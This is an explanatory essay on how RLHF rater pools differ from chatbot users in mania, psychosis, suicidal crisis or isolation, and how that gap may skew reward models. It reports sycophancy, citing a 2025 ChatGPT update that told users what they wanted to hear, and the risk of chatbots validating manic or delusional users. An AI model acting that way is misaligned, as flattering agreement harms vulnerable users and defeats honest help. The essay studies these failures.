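# The mismatch between the people who rate AI replies and the users those replies affect most

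## How human feedback trains a chatbot, and which users it may fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can fully spell out as rules, such as whether an answer is clear, tactful or useful. The method became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and it remains a standard part of turning a language model into a chatbot.

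Paid raters provide much of the feedback used to train a chatbot. They read two or more replies to the same message and mark the best one. A small share of the chatbot's users are manic, psychotic, suicidal or badly isolated, and a poor reply can harm them far more than it would harm a rater. This difference between raters and users may build systematic errors into the chatbot.

### From example replies to a trained chatbot

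After its first training, on an enormous body of text, a language model can only continue text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. Given the beginning of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Lambert divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps.

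Developers first teach the model to answer by training it to imitate example replies. OpenAI uses ideal replies written by people or existing models, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of how it updates ChatGPT.

Next, raters compare replies. Suppose a user writes that they have slept three hours a night all week, have never felt better, and want help with a letter resigning from their job tomorrow so they can put their savings into an idea. Reply A is a polished resignation letter with a line of congratulation. Reply B offers to draft the letter but mentions the missing sleep and suggests waiting a few days and talking the plan over with someone close. A rater picks one. The developer records the message, both replies and the choice, but often not the reason for it. The developer then uses many thousands of these records, called preference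 data, to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a conversation and a reply and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model until the replies that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

In the last step, the chatbot writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No rater needs to read these replies. If raters mostly prefer replies like A, which complete the task without unrequested concern, the reward model will tend to score such replies highly even in conversations no rater saw, and the chatbot will write more of them.

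RLHF is now only part of this stage of training. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. That does little for the resignation letter, since no program can confirm that a reply was right for the person who received it. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In a conversation with someone frightened or elated, the chatbot's tone, what it affirms and what it asks about are most of what matters.

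### Who supplies the feedback in 2026

Paid raters are the classic source of human feedback, and Lambert notes a large industry of companies that sell RLHF training as a service. Other sources of feedback have quite different relationships to the user.

Users themselves press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose between two replies on the screen. OpenAI checks these reactions when it tests a new model on a small number of users, and in April 2025 it also used thumbs data in training as an additional reward signal. The company began withdrawing that update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. This signal has problems, but unlike a paid rater, the person giving it may be the one in crisis.

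Developers turn to specialists when ordinary raters lack the necessary knowledge. For mental health, these are mostly clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 such specialists, who wrote ideal replies and rated the safety of the models' replies.

Feedback can also come from an AI judge, a language model that compares a reply with written rules and returns a score. The rules may be a constitution or model specification, which is a developer's general account of how its model should behave, or a rubric, which is a marking scheme for one prompt. Lambert (latest version November 2026) has separate sections on AI feedback and rubrics, and also covers how to balance AI judgements against human ones. An AI judge costs little and works without fatigue, but people still influence its scores. People wrote the rules,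 and the judge is usually a model that has itself been trained on human preferences, so it may reproduce the raters' preferences.

Companies mostly keep secret how much each source of feedback counts. OpenAI says it considers factors including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its model specification and whether users like the reply. It also says the relative weights of these factors shape the model's behaviour, but it does not publish them. An outsider who reads a bad reply to a suicidal user therefore cannot tell how much the choices of paid raters, or of anyone else, contributed to it.

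### States that change what a good reply is

Mania is a period of unusually high or irritable mood and high energy, typically lasting a week or more. The person sleeps little, thinks and talks fast, often overrates their own abilities, and may take large risks with money or work. Encouragement suits most people who have a new plan, but it can rush a manic person into a decision they cannot reverse. Reply B is therefore probably better for the user with the resignation letter if that user is manic. If they are merely excited and have a newborn at home, Reply A may be better and Reply B may irritate them.

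Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. People may hold delusions (fixed false beliefs), hear or see things that are not there, or think in a disordered way. The charity Psychosis Australia, quoted by the Australian Psychological Society, also includes changes in emotion and motivation in its definition. A reply that agrees with a delusion can strengthen it, while one that flatly contradicts it may frighten the person or end the conversation. OpenAI published an example of the kind of reply it aims for, in which a user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, says plainly that nothing in the sky can take or insert thoughts, offers breathing and grounding exercises, and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or the American crisis line. A rater who took the same message for the start of a science fiction story would reasonably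 prefer a reply that continued the story.

In a suicidal crisis, thoughts of suicide become pressing and the person may form an intention or a plan. The crisis can pass within hours or days, so what happens in that time matters a great deal. Information that is harmless to almost everyone who asks for it becomes dangerous, and a complete answer, which is usually better, becomes worse. Refusing and giving only a telephone number withholds information about means, but it can also leave the person alone with the thought of suicide. It is better for the chatbot to ask directly about the danger and try to involve other people.

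OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" as a non-diagnostic term for signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Even if each warm reply is harmless by itself, months of conversations can take the place of a person's friends. In OpenAI's example, a user says they would rather talk to AIs than to people. The chatbot thanks them, describes itself as an addition to human company, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A reply that is too cool can also harm a severely isolated user, who may have spoken to no one else that day.

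### How many users are in these states

In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated how often signs of these states appear in ChatGPT conversations. The company announced 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. The third column below applies the 2025 rates to the newer count.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | At 1.2 billion weekly users | Share of messages |
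|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.8 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.8 million | 0.03% |

At the old user count, the first two rows came to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The larger numbers hold only if the rates have not changed, and there is good reason to doubt that because both the chatbot and its users have changed in a year. The rows also can't be added together, because some users show more than one kind of sign. The 1.2 billion figure is not a count of individual people. A study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which Radar Digital cites, counted logged-in users by their credentials and everyone else by browser cookies, so one person with two accounts could appear twice.

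The percentages are uncertain because false alarms can distort any count of something rare. Suppose that 7 users in every 10,000 are in a given state, and that a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will flag about 17 users, of whom 10 are false alarms. Halving the rate of false alarms would lower the total to 12, although nobody's condition has changed. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false positives in order to find enough of the real cases, and warns that small differences in method can change the results considerably.

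The detector can also miss users who are unwell, because it works only from their conversations. A manic user who asks for a spreadsheet and mentions nothing else would pass as an ordinary customer. Clinical evidence suggests that this group matters. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of patients at one large medical centre whose psychosis appeared to be linked to chatbot use. Such cases were rare, and 61% of them involved people in their first episode. Someone in a first episode usually has no diagnosis to mention to a chatbot and may not know that anything is wrong.

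These figures give a sense of scale, but none of them measures harm. A user with signs of psychosis may have received an excellent reply, and OpenAI's estimates do not show how many people a reply made worse. Close to a million weekly users is a large group to fail, yet a developer who drew 100,000 messages at random for raters would expect only about ten with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

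### The claim, and three ways it could be true

People in these rare states are called tail users, after the thin end of a statistical distribution. The claim to test is that raters differ from tail users in ways that make the trained chatbot systematically worse for those users. Raters' random errors largely cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but the training described above would amplify a shared tendency to prefer the wrong sort of reply.

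The claim bundles together three differences that can exist separately.

Raters are different people from the users most affected, and perhaps few of them have ever been manic or psychotic, or have lived with someone who was. A rater who once emptied a savings account during a manic week would read a request for a resignation letter with some alarm, while another rater might see an ambitious person who needs a template. If this is the problem, developers could address it by recruiting more raters with this kind of experience.

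Raters are also in a different state of mind from the users most affected. A person with bipolar disorder who works as a rater is presumably fairly well on the days they do it, and may find it hard to recall how a cautious reply sounded at the height of an episode. Raters may also be bored, tired or strained from reading one distressing conversation after another. Recruiting more raters with the disorder would not close this gap, because the same person can be well when rating replies and unwell when using a chatbot a few months later.

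Raters judge someone else's conversation from outside, and they see just the text, sometimes only part of it. They do not know whether the user has a newborn or is in the fifth day of a manic episode. If the user was drafting a letter, raters never learn whether it was sent, and they lose nothing if it was. This would be true even of a rater with the same history and mood as the user.

The difference between raters and the users most affected is not necessarily a defect, however. People value some distance in a doctor or a level-headed friend, and the manic user would quite possibly choose Reply A without hesitation. On that view, the rater's calm protects the user, and ratings made during a crisis would make matters worse. A chatbot can also fail tail users for reasons that have little to do with who the raters are: the text it was first trained on, badly weighted thumbs-up and thumbs-down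 feedback, or the scarcity of such conversations among those that are rated. Any of these could produce a bad reply to someone in crisis, so the reply alone cannot show whether the raters were at fault.

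## Who the raters are and what state they are in

Most of what is public about the people who rate chatbot replies comes from a few papers developers published between 2020 and 2022. The developers described small groups of contractors by age, nationality and education, but wrote almost nothing about the contractors' mood or experience of mental illness. Evidence on mood and mental illness has to come from surveys of online workers, reporting on data work, and psychology experiments in which calm people predict what they or others would want in an intense state.

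### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI gave the fullest account of its raters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, choosing them partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked replies that the researchers had already judged, and the team looked for roughly 75% agreement on both tasks. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. OpenAI asked about topics and groups to get some variety among the raters, because it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group.

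The agreement test may matter more than the raters' nationality for tail users. A candidate who has been manic might see an emergency in a request for a resignation letter. If the researchers preferred the plain letter, that candidate would lose marks for noticing something the researchers missed.

Anthropic did nearly the opposite. Bai, Jones and colleagues recruited American workers from Upwork and from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the most prolific (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They did not filter workers by agreement, and they let workers use their own common sense to decide what was helpful or harmful. The Anthropic percentages below come from *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the developers of six model families have published about this kind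 of training.

| | OpenAI's InstructGPT raters | Anthropic's 2022 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Size of main group | about 40 | about 30 |
| Nationality or location | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | all in the United States |
| Ethnicity | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% white | 68% white |
| Age | 74% under 35 | about 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | 89% with a degree | more than 70% with a degree |

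The OpenAI percentages come from the 19 raters who chose to answer a survey, so each person accounts for about five percentage points. The survey also covered gender but not health.

Even a complete table of raters would count people rather than the judgements each one made. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes Anthropic's red team, the people it hired to provoke bad replies from a model. About 50 of the 324 American workers wrote some 80% of the attacks. If ranking work is as lopsided, a few dozen people supply most of the preferences, and a survey of the whole workforce mostly describes people who contributed little.

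Developers recognised early that the choice of raters could matter. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that labellers should include people from groups the model affects, and reported that their own labellers were more likely to be white and American. Google's team acknowledged in *LaMDA* (2022), a paper about an early chatbot, that its crowdworkers might not reflect its users. Unusually, the team also asked whether the volunteers who conversed with the model had a disability. But it grouped mental health difficulties with blindness, deafness and problems with movement, speech and learning, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the volunteers had ever been depressed or psychotic.

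Later documents disclose much less about raters. Chalkidis reviewed those published up to August 2025 and found no further information from OpenAI on how it hired raters after InstructGPT. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 model without disclosing how many people made them or who they were. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnicity for certain data work, but did not make clear whether that included ranking. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic states only that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers. By then developers were using models to produce much of their training data, and some of the newest reports did not indicate whether human comparisons were still used. Nobody outside the companies can therefore infer from the 2022 tables who rates replies for a chatbot in use today.

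### Pay, strain and mental health

The contrast between raters and tail users assumes that raters are rested, fairly paid and in ordinary states of mind, but people rarely check this. The InstructGPT survey partly supports the assumption. Of the 19 respondents, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and nobody disagreed. All but one found the work enjoyable, and about a third found it repetitive. The survey was anonymous, but the respondents were contractors giving feedback to the company that paid them, and unhappy raters may not have replied. None of the published questions concerned stress or tiredness.

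Surveys of MTurk workers are less reassuring. *The importance of assessing clinical phenomena in Mechanical Turk research* (Arditte et al., 2016) found that 3 to 19 times as many workers scored above clinical cutoffs for various conditions as national figures would predict. Symptoms of depression and social anxiety were about as severe as in people with a diagnosis. Careless answering could explain some of this, because people who answer a symptom questionnaire at random report many symptoms.

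*The Turker blues* examined whether inattentive and fake respondents inflate the rate of depression among MTurk workers, using two sets of data from 2,692 and 2,354 workers. They did, but with them removed the rate was still 1.6 to 3.6 times that of the general population. Differences in demographics, health and exercise explained only about half of the excess. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *MTurk Workers Are More Depressed—But “Bots” and Demographic Differences Inflate the Data*, up to 11% of MTurk participants may meet the criteria for major depression, compared with 3% to 7% of the general population.

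At that rate, a group of 40 raters would include about four people with depression. The estimate is shaky because it comes from people who take part in psychology studies on MTurk, where only some developers have recruited raters. Still, it suggests that raters may resemble depressed users more than is usually assumed. It gives no reason to think the same about users with mania or psychosis. The surveys also did not measure whether depressed workers choose different replies.

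Journalists have described far worse conditions, though mostly in a different job. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. These workers sorted passages into categories rather than choosing between a chatbot's replies.

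*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes evidence about content moderators and safety labellers from evidence about people who rank replies. Content moderators and safety labellers have reported repeated exposure to violent material, high quotas, insecure contracts and little support. Direct evidence about people who rank replies is scarce. The same contractors may move workers between the two jobs, but public sources rarely show who did which task or what they had read beforehand. The hypothesis that strain shifts raters' preferences in a shared direction therefore remains untested.

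Some raters are also red-teamers. For Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness data, raters tried to draw harmful replies out of a model and then chose the more harmful of two. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teaming carries its own risks to mental health, because workers must engage with the model as an adversary would. It compares them with actors, therapists and conflict photographers, whose professions have developed ways to protect people doing emotionally demanding work. Psychological research on red-teamers is limited, as *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) points out, so it is hard to establish how often they come to harm.

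Anthropic's red-teaming paid much more than the Kenyan rates. The company paid MTurk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and estimated they could finish at least two sets an hour, which comes to $15 to $19. Upwork contractors received $20 an hour. Anthropic also paid for some ranking work by the task. This rewards speed, which is a poor incentive when the better reply depends on a detail mentioned once in a long message, such as the user having slept three hours.

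Some raters are probably tired, depressed or upset by what they read, though the public evidence cannot establish how many. But this strain doesn't make them similar to the users whom AI replies affect most. A rater at the end of a long shift may well prefer the reply that is quicker to read, but that preference doesn't help a user who has barely slept in a week and feels wonderful.

### Whether a different rater gives a different rating

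The make-up of the group matters because people judge replies differently. In 2023 researchers at Google released DICES, a dataset in which dozens of people judged the safety of each conversation with a chatbot. Christopher Homan and colleagues analysed judgements from 252 of these raters on 1,340 conversations. They found that gender and ethnicity affected judgements in combination, especially among South Asian and East Asian women, so looking at either trait alone would miss part of the difference. Indigenous and South Asian raters were particularly sensitive to how harmful a conversation was.

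PRISM, released in 2024, studies preferences more directly. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people in 75 countries talk to 21 language models and score the replies. Which models scored highest depended partly on who was in the sample.

Using an AI judge does not remove the problem. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with human annotators on four collections of online comments. The annotators disagreed with the majority label between 26% and 47% of the time, depending on the collection. The models' labels consistently differed more from those of some demographic groups than from those of others. The larger models were also more confident than the smaller ones when they gave a label that no human annotator had chosen. The task was content moderation rather than ranking, but the results are a reason to ask whose judgement an AI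 judge reproduces.

All of this concerns lasting traits, but for tail users it may matter more that the same rater can judge the same thing differently on two occasions. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked in PRISM for cases where one person had scored almost the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

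They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. One annotator gave the maximum score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded version of it. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the rest did. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

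That figure does not establish that the consistent annotators were right. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The annotators were also rating requests, whereas preference data record choices between replies. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving less weight to their ratings, would improve a reward model.

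In the same study, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the raters' inconsistency, so a developer could not have avoided it by recruiting different kinds of people. Tiredness or mood might account for some of it, but the study did not isolate their effect. The researchers also classified 44 cases in which a rater gave very different ratings to an exactly repeated exchange. They concluded that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of these cases and had formed one on the spot in another 14. Raters seem likely to form an opinion on the spot when they judge a reply to a possibly manic stranger, because few will have a settled view on how much concern a reply about a resignation letter should show.

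### The hot-cold empathy gap

OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT recommended that raters decide borderline cases by imagining themselves as the user and asking which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This is a sensible test for a request to summarise an article, but psychological evidence suggests that people are bad at answering that question when the user is in crisis.

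George Loewenstein, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a "hot-cold empathy gap." A person in a hot state feels a bodily drive or strong emotion, such as hunger, pain, craving or fear. People in a cold state underestimate how much a hot state would change what they want. People in a hot state also overestimate how long their present wishes will last.

In an early example, published in 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 women about anaesthesia before, during and after labour. They generally wanted to avoid it when asked a month before the birth, changed their minds during active labour, and returned to their first view afterwards. In a 2014 experiment, Geoffrey Fisher and Antonio Rangel asked people to bid for snacks they would eat later. Hungry people bid about 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid about 19 cents too little for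 one they would eat when hungry. Similarly, Michael Sayette and colleagues found in 2008 that smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one during a craving.

The direction of the effect has held up across several drives and laboratories, but its size is much less certain. Many of the studies were small, including a frequently cited experiment on sexual arousal that used 35 male students. Much of the work was also done before researchers commonly registered their predictions in advance, a practice that makes it harder to report only the analyses that succeeded. Nor can we estimate how badly a calm person misjudges despair from a gap of 20 cents on a snack.

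Raters judge on behalf of someone else, so they also have to imagine that person's state. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein tested this kind of judgment in 2003 by asking people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than people about to exercise to think that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger. People apparently use their own physical state to guess a stranger's. However, Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth found in 2012 that people stop doing this when the stranger seems different enough. Their cold or thirsty participants projected those feelings onto people who shared their politics, but not onto people with opposing views. A rater who sees a psychotic user as a very different sort of person may therefore make little use of their own feelings, even when those feelings would help.

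Choosing raters who have been through something similar to the user does not reliably fix the mismatch. In 2015 Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren reported that people who had endured bullying or unemployment judged someone who failed to cope with the same hardship more harshly than people who had never faced it. People still going through the hardship did not show the same harshness. Those who had come through it seemed to remember it as easier to overcome than it was. The participants were judging a person rather than choosing a reply, so the result does not establish how former patients would rate chatbots. But it is risky to assume that people who were once distressed will make the same judgements as people who are distressed now.

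Any of this applies to mania or psychosis only by analogy. Hunger makes food more attractive without changing a person's other beliefs, whereas mania and psychosis change beliefs too. The empathy gap also concerns predictions of what someone wants, and what a manic user wants is a poor guide to the best reply. The gap looks more serious for suicidal users, because the rater has to guess whether a paragraph of telephone numbers will feel like help or a brush-off to someone in despair.

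### What a balanced panel would still lack

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, if a developer recruited 1,500 raters who matched its users on age, gender, nationality and education, about one of them would show such signs in a given week. A group of 40 would usually include nobody who did. The one rater in the larger group might well be too ill to work, or might fail a test of whether they agree with the researchers. Matching raters to users more closely on demographics would hardly change this, because these states are rare in every group that a developer is likely to balance.

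Recruiting people with bipolar disorder would add raters who have experienced mania, but they would mostly be well while working. Depression is a partial exception, because the MTurk surveys suggest that an ordinary group of raters already includes several depressed people, although the developer does not know which ratings are theirs.

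## How a gap between raters and users becomes an error in the reward model

Differences between raters and users affect a chatbot only if they change the scores its reward model gives. Those scores can go wrong in three ways. Raters may choose the worse reply, the data may contain too few relevant conversations, or the right choice may depend on a fact missing from the conversation. Better raters would prevent wrong choices, but they would do little about missing conversations or missing facts.

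### The Bradley-Terry model

Reward models usually rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a score, called its reward, and the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward of reply A, and exp(r(A)) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power r(A). If the two rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so a reward shows only how a reply compares with others to the same message.

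Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If a share p of raters choose A, the best-fitting lead for A is log(p / (1 − p)), known as the log-odds. A 73% share gives a lead of about 1 point.

This step sets the gap between two replies' reward model scores according to how often raters prefer one to the other. The formula gives the same weight to a vote against Reply B from a rater who finds it slightly fussy and a vote against Reply A from a rater who thinks it could cost the user their savings.

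### Three routes to error

The user who wants to resign after a week of three-hour nights can receive a bad reply by any of these routes.

| Route | What happens | Would more data of the same kind help? | Would better raters help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | Raters read about the missing sleep and still choose the congratulation | No | Yes |
| Coverage error | Raters would choose well, but hardly any such messages reach them | Only in very large amounts | Not by itself |
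| Hidden state | The user never mentions the missing sleep | No | Hardly, unless the reward model also gets the missing fact |

The simplest way the gap becomes an error in the reward model is through wrong labels. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a reply that congratulates a user who is plainly manic. The reward model then learns to score that worse reply 0.85 higher than the better one, and a million more choices by similar raters would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

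According to a proof in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a developer cannot detect the mistake from the choices alone. In the paper's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the rater's attention multiplied by the difference in value between the replies, plus a default, the rater's leaning when they barely read. A 70% share for the congratulation fits raters who read carefully and value it 0.85 points more. It fits equally well if raters would value the cautious reply one point more on reflection, but read with 0.3 of full attention and have a default of 1.15 towards the congratulation. A larger reward model cannot separate these explanations, because they predict the same choices. The developer would need other evidence, such as a slow second reading of the same pairs.

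### Too few cases to learn from

Only about ten of 100,000 comparisons from ordinary traffic would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, at OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.01%. If 80% of good judges would choose the cautious reply in such cases, a sample of ten could easily show six votes for it, or all ten. A reward model fitted to those ten votes alone would give the cautious reply a lead of 0.4 points in the first case and an infinite lead in the second.

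In practice the reward model's scores for those ten cases also depend on what it has learned from similar messages. The messages most like a manic user's business plan are other people's business plans, and raters tend to like encouraging replies to those. The model's scores therefore lean towards replies that suit ordinary users who write in a similar way.

Larger datasets help less than their size suggests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of reward models trained on a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. At OpenAI's rate, 26 million pairs would include about 2,600 with signs of psychosis or mania, although these pairs are not a sample of ChatGPT traffic. That might be enough to learn from, but a reward model that got all of them wrong would lose only 0.01 percentage points of overall accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long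 theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that a model can be highly accurate on new comparisons and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

Developers can also search for rare cases. OpenAI had experts compare its models on 677 challenging mental health conversations. A random sample would need almost seven million messages to include that many with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported those comparisons as a test of the finished model, so readers cannot tell from them how many such cases its reward models trained on.

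Other research gives some reason to distrust reward models on unfamiliar cases. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), strong models trained on preference labels from weaker ones could look successful on data like their training data and still fail on other preference datasets. One possible explanation, from *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025), is that the parts of a reward model that handle rare cases get little training, so their scores may be overconfident. However, that paper makes this point to argue for a method it proposes. The shift between datasets in the first paper is also only a rough stand-in for the shift from an ordinary user to one with psychosis.

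### When the text hides the user's state

Now suppose the user asks for the resignation letter without mentioning sleep. The message is merely excited, and the same words come from a well writer 98% of the time and a manic writer 2% of the time. Suppose also that the raters somehow know each writer's state and judge correctly. They prefer a validating reply with probability 0.70 when the writer is well and 0.05 when the writer is manic. The reward model receives the message without the state, so it fits the average:

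0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.687

The log-odds of 0.687 are about 0.79, so the reward model scores validation about 0.79 points higher for everyone who sends this message. That includes every manic writer, for whom validation is the wrong reply, even though every label was right.

Real raters do not know which writers are manic. If they assumed every writer was well, they would choose validation 70% of the time, giving the validating reply a lead of 0.85 points. Telling them each writer's true state would change that lead by only 0.06 points. As long as the reward model cannot tell the writers apart, replacing ordinary raters with psychiatrists would barely change its score.

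Whether a single reply should suit the 98% rather than the 2% depends on the stakes, which the votes don't measure. Suppose that, compared with the cautious reply, validation gives 1 point of benefit to a writer who is well and does 100 points of harm to a manic one. Its average value is 0.98 − 2.00, or about −1, so the cautious reply would be better for the group as a whole. If the harm to a manic writer were 20 points, validation would be better. The two replies are equally good at 49 points of harm, and the preference data doesn't show whether the real harm is above or below that.

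The problem disappears if the writer's state is clear from the text. If every manic writer mentioned sleeping three hours a night and no well writer did, the reward model could learn a lead of 2.94 for caution in messages that mention it and 0.85 for validation in the rest. Real clues are less reliable. Suppose 60% of manic writers mention hardly sleeping, as do 2% of well writers, perhaps because they have a newborn. Manic writers then send 38% of the messages that mention it. The average preference for validation in those messages falls to 0.45, and the cautious reply leads by only 0.19. The 40% of manic writers who don't mention it still get validation. With these preferences, a clue changes the winning reply only if manic writers send more than about 31% of the messages that contain it.

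*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge can miss without knowing the user. The researchers collected answers to questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then leading models. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a detailed profile. For highly vulnerable users, whose profiles combined problems such as debt, illness and isolation, ratings of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

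The researchers then put up to five facts about the user into the question. The safety score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, about a point below the score the AI judge gave without a profile. The choice of facts made little difference, because regular chatbot users said they would disclose nearly the same ones that professionals considered most relevant. The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Disclosure is also harder for a manic user than for someone in debt, because a manic user may feel better than ever and see no problem to disclose.

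Reward models sometimes misjudge replies even when the user states a preference. *RMGAP* (2026) tested them on sets of four replies in different styles, each matched with a prompt asking for that style. Two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models scored the matching reply higher in 68% and 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, an 8-billion-parameter model from that series had ranked first among open reward models on seven other benchmarks. A user's mania is usually much harder to detect from a message than a request for a particular style.

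### One score for people who need different replies

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out the general form of the hidden-state problem. It uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, including who the rater is, what instructions they followed and whether they made a mistake. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training with unlimited data ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the other possible replies when everyone's votes are pooled.

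One example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Training on these users' votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most students gain slightly, but those who need the grant lose a great deal.

The researchers also proved that no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. They warn that catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they do not conclude that the strongest preferences should always win. A chatbot that treated every excited user as manic would be insulting and often useless.

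Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters' choices differed because of context missing from the data. Researchers tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters chose the more helpful reply in one half and the more harmless reply in the other. They trained reward models on both halves without indicating which was which, then had the models score safe and harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

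| Reward model and training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional rows describe the version that spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. Using its average score gave slightly worse results than ordinary training. The improvement came from using a pessimistic score, taken from the low end of each reply's range, at the first percentile. This rule is appealing for a message that might come from a manic user, because a reply that is excellent for most people and disastrous for a few would score badly.

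However, it may not work for tail users. The hidden context in Anthropic's data split the comparisons in half, but the manic writers in the earlier example moved the vote only from 0.70 to 0.687. If the raters do not know which writers are manic, their votes will not reflect the mania.

A split vote is also hard to interpret. Raters may have lasting differences, or they may have been forced to choose between replies they did not clearly rank. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when pairwise data can distinguish these explanations. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that developers need comparisons of three replies to identify hidden groups. Such comparisons would help only if the groups chose differently.

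### Whether strain pushes raters in one direction

Raters' working conditions could also cause label errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how strain might do this even if each rater works independently. The overall preference for a certain kind of reply shifts by the fraction of ratings made under strain, multiplied by the amount strain raises the chance of choosing that kind of reply. If strain affects 20% of ratings and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points. A preference of 0.50 becomes 0.53, which gives the favoured reply an extra 0.12 points of reward.

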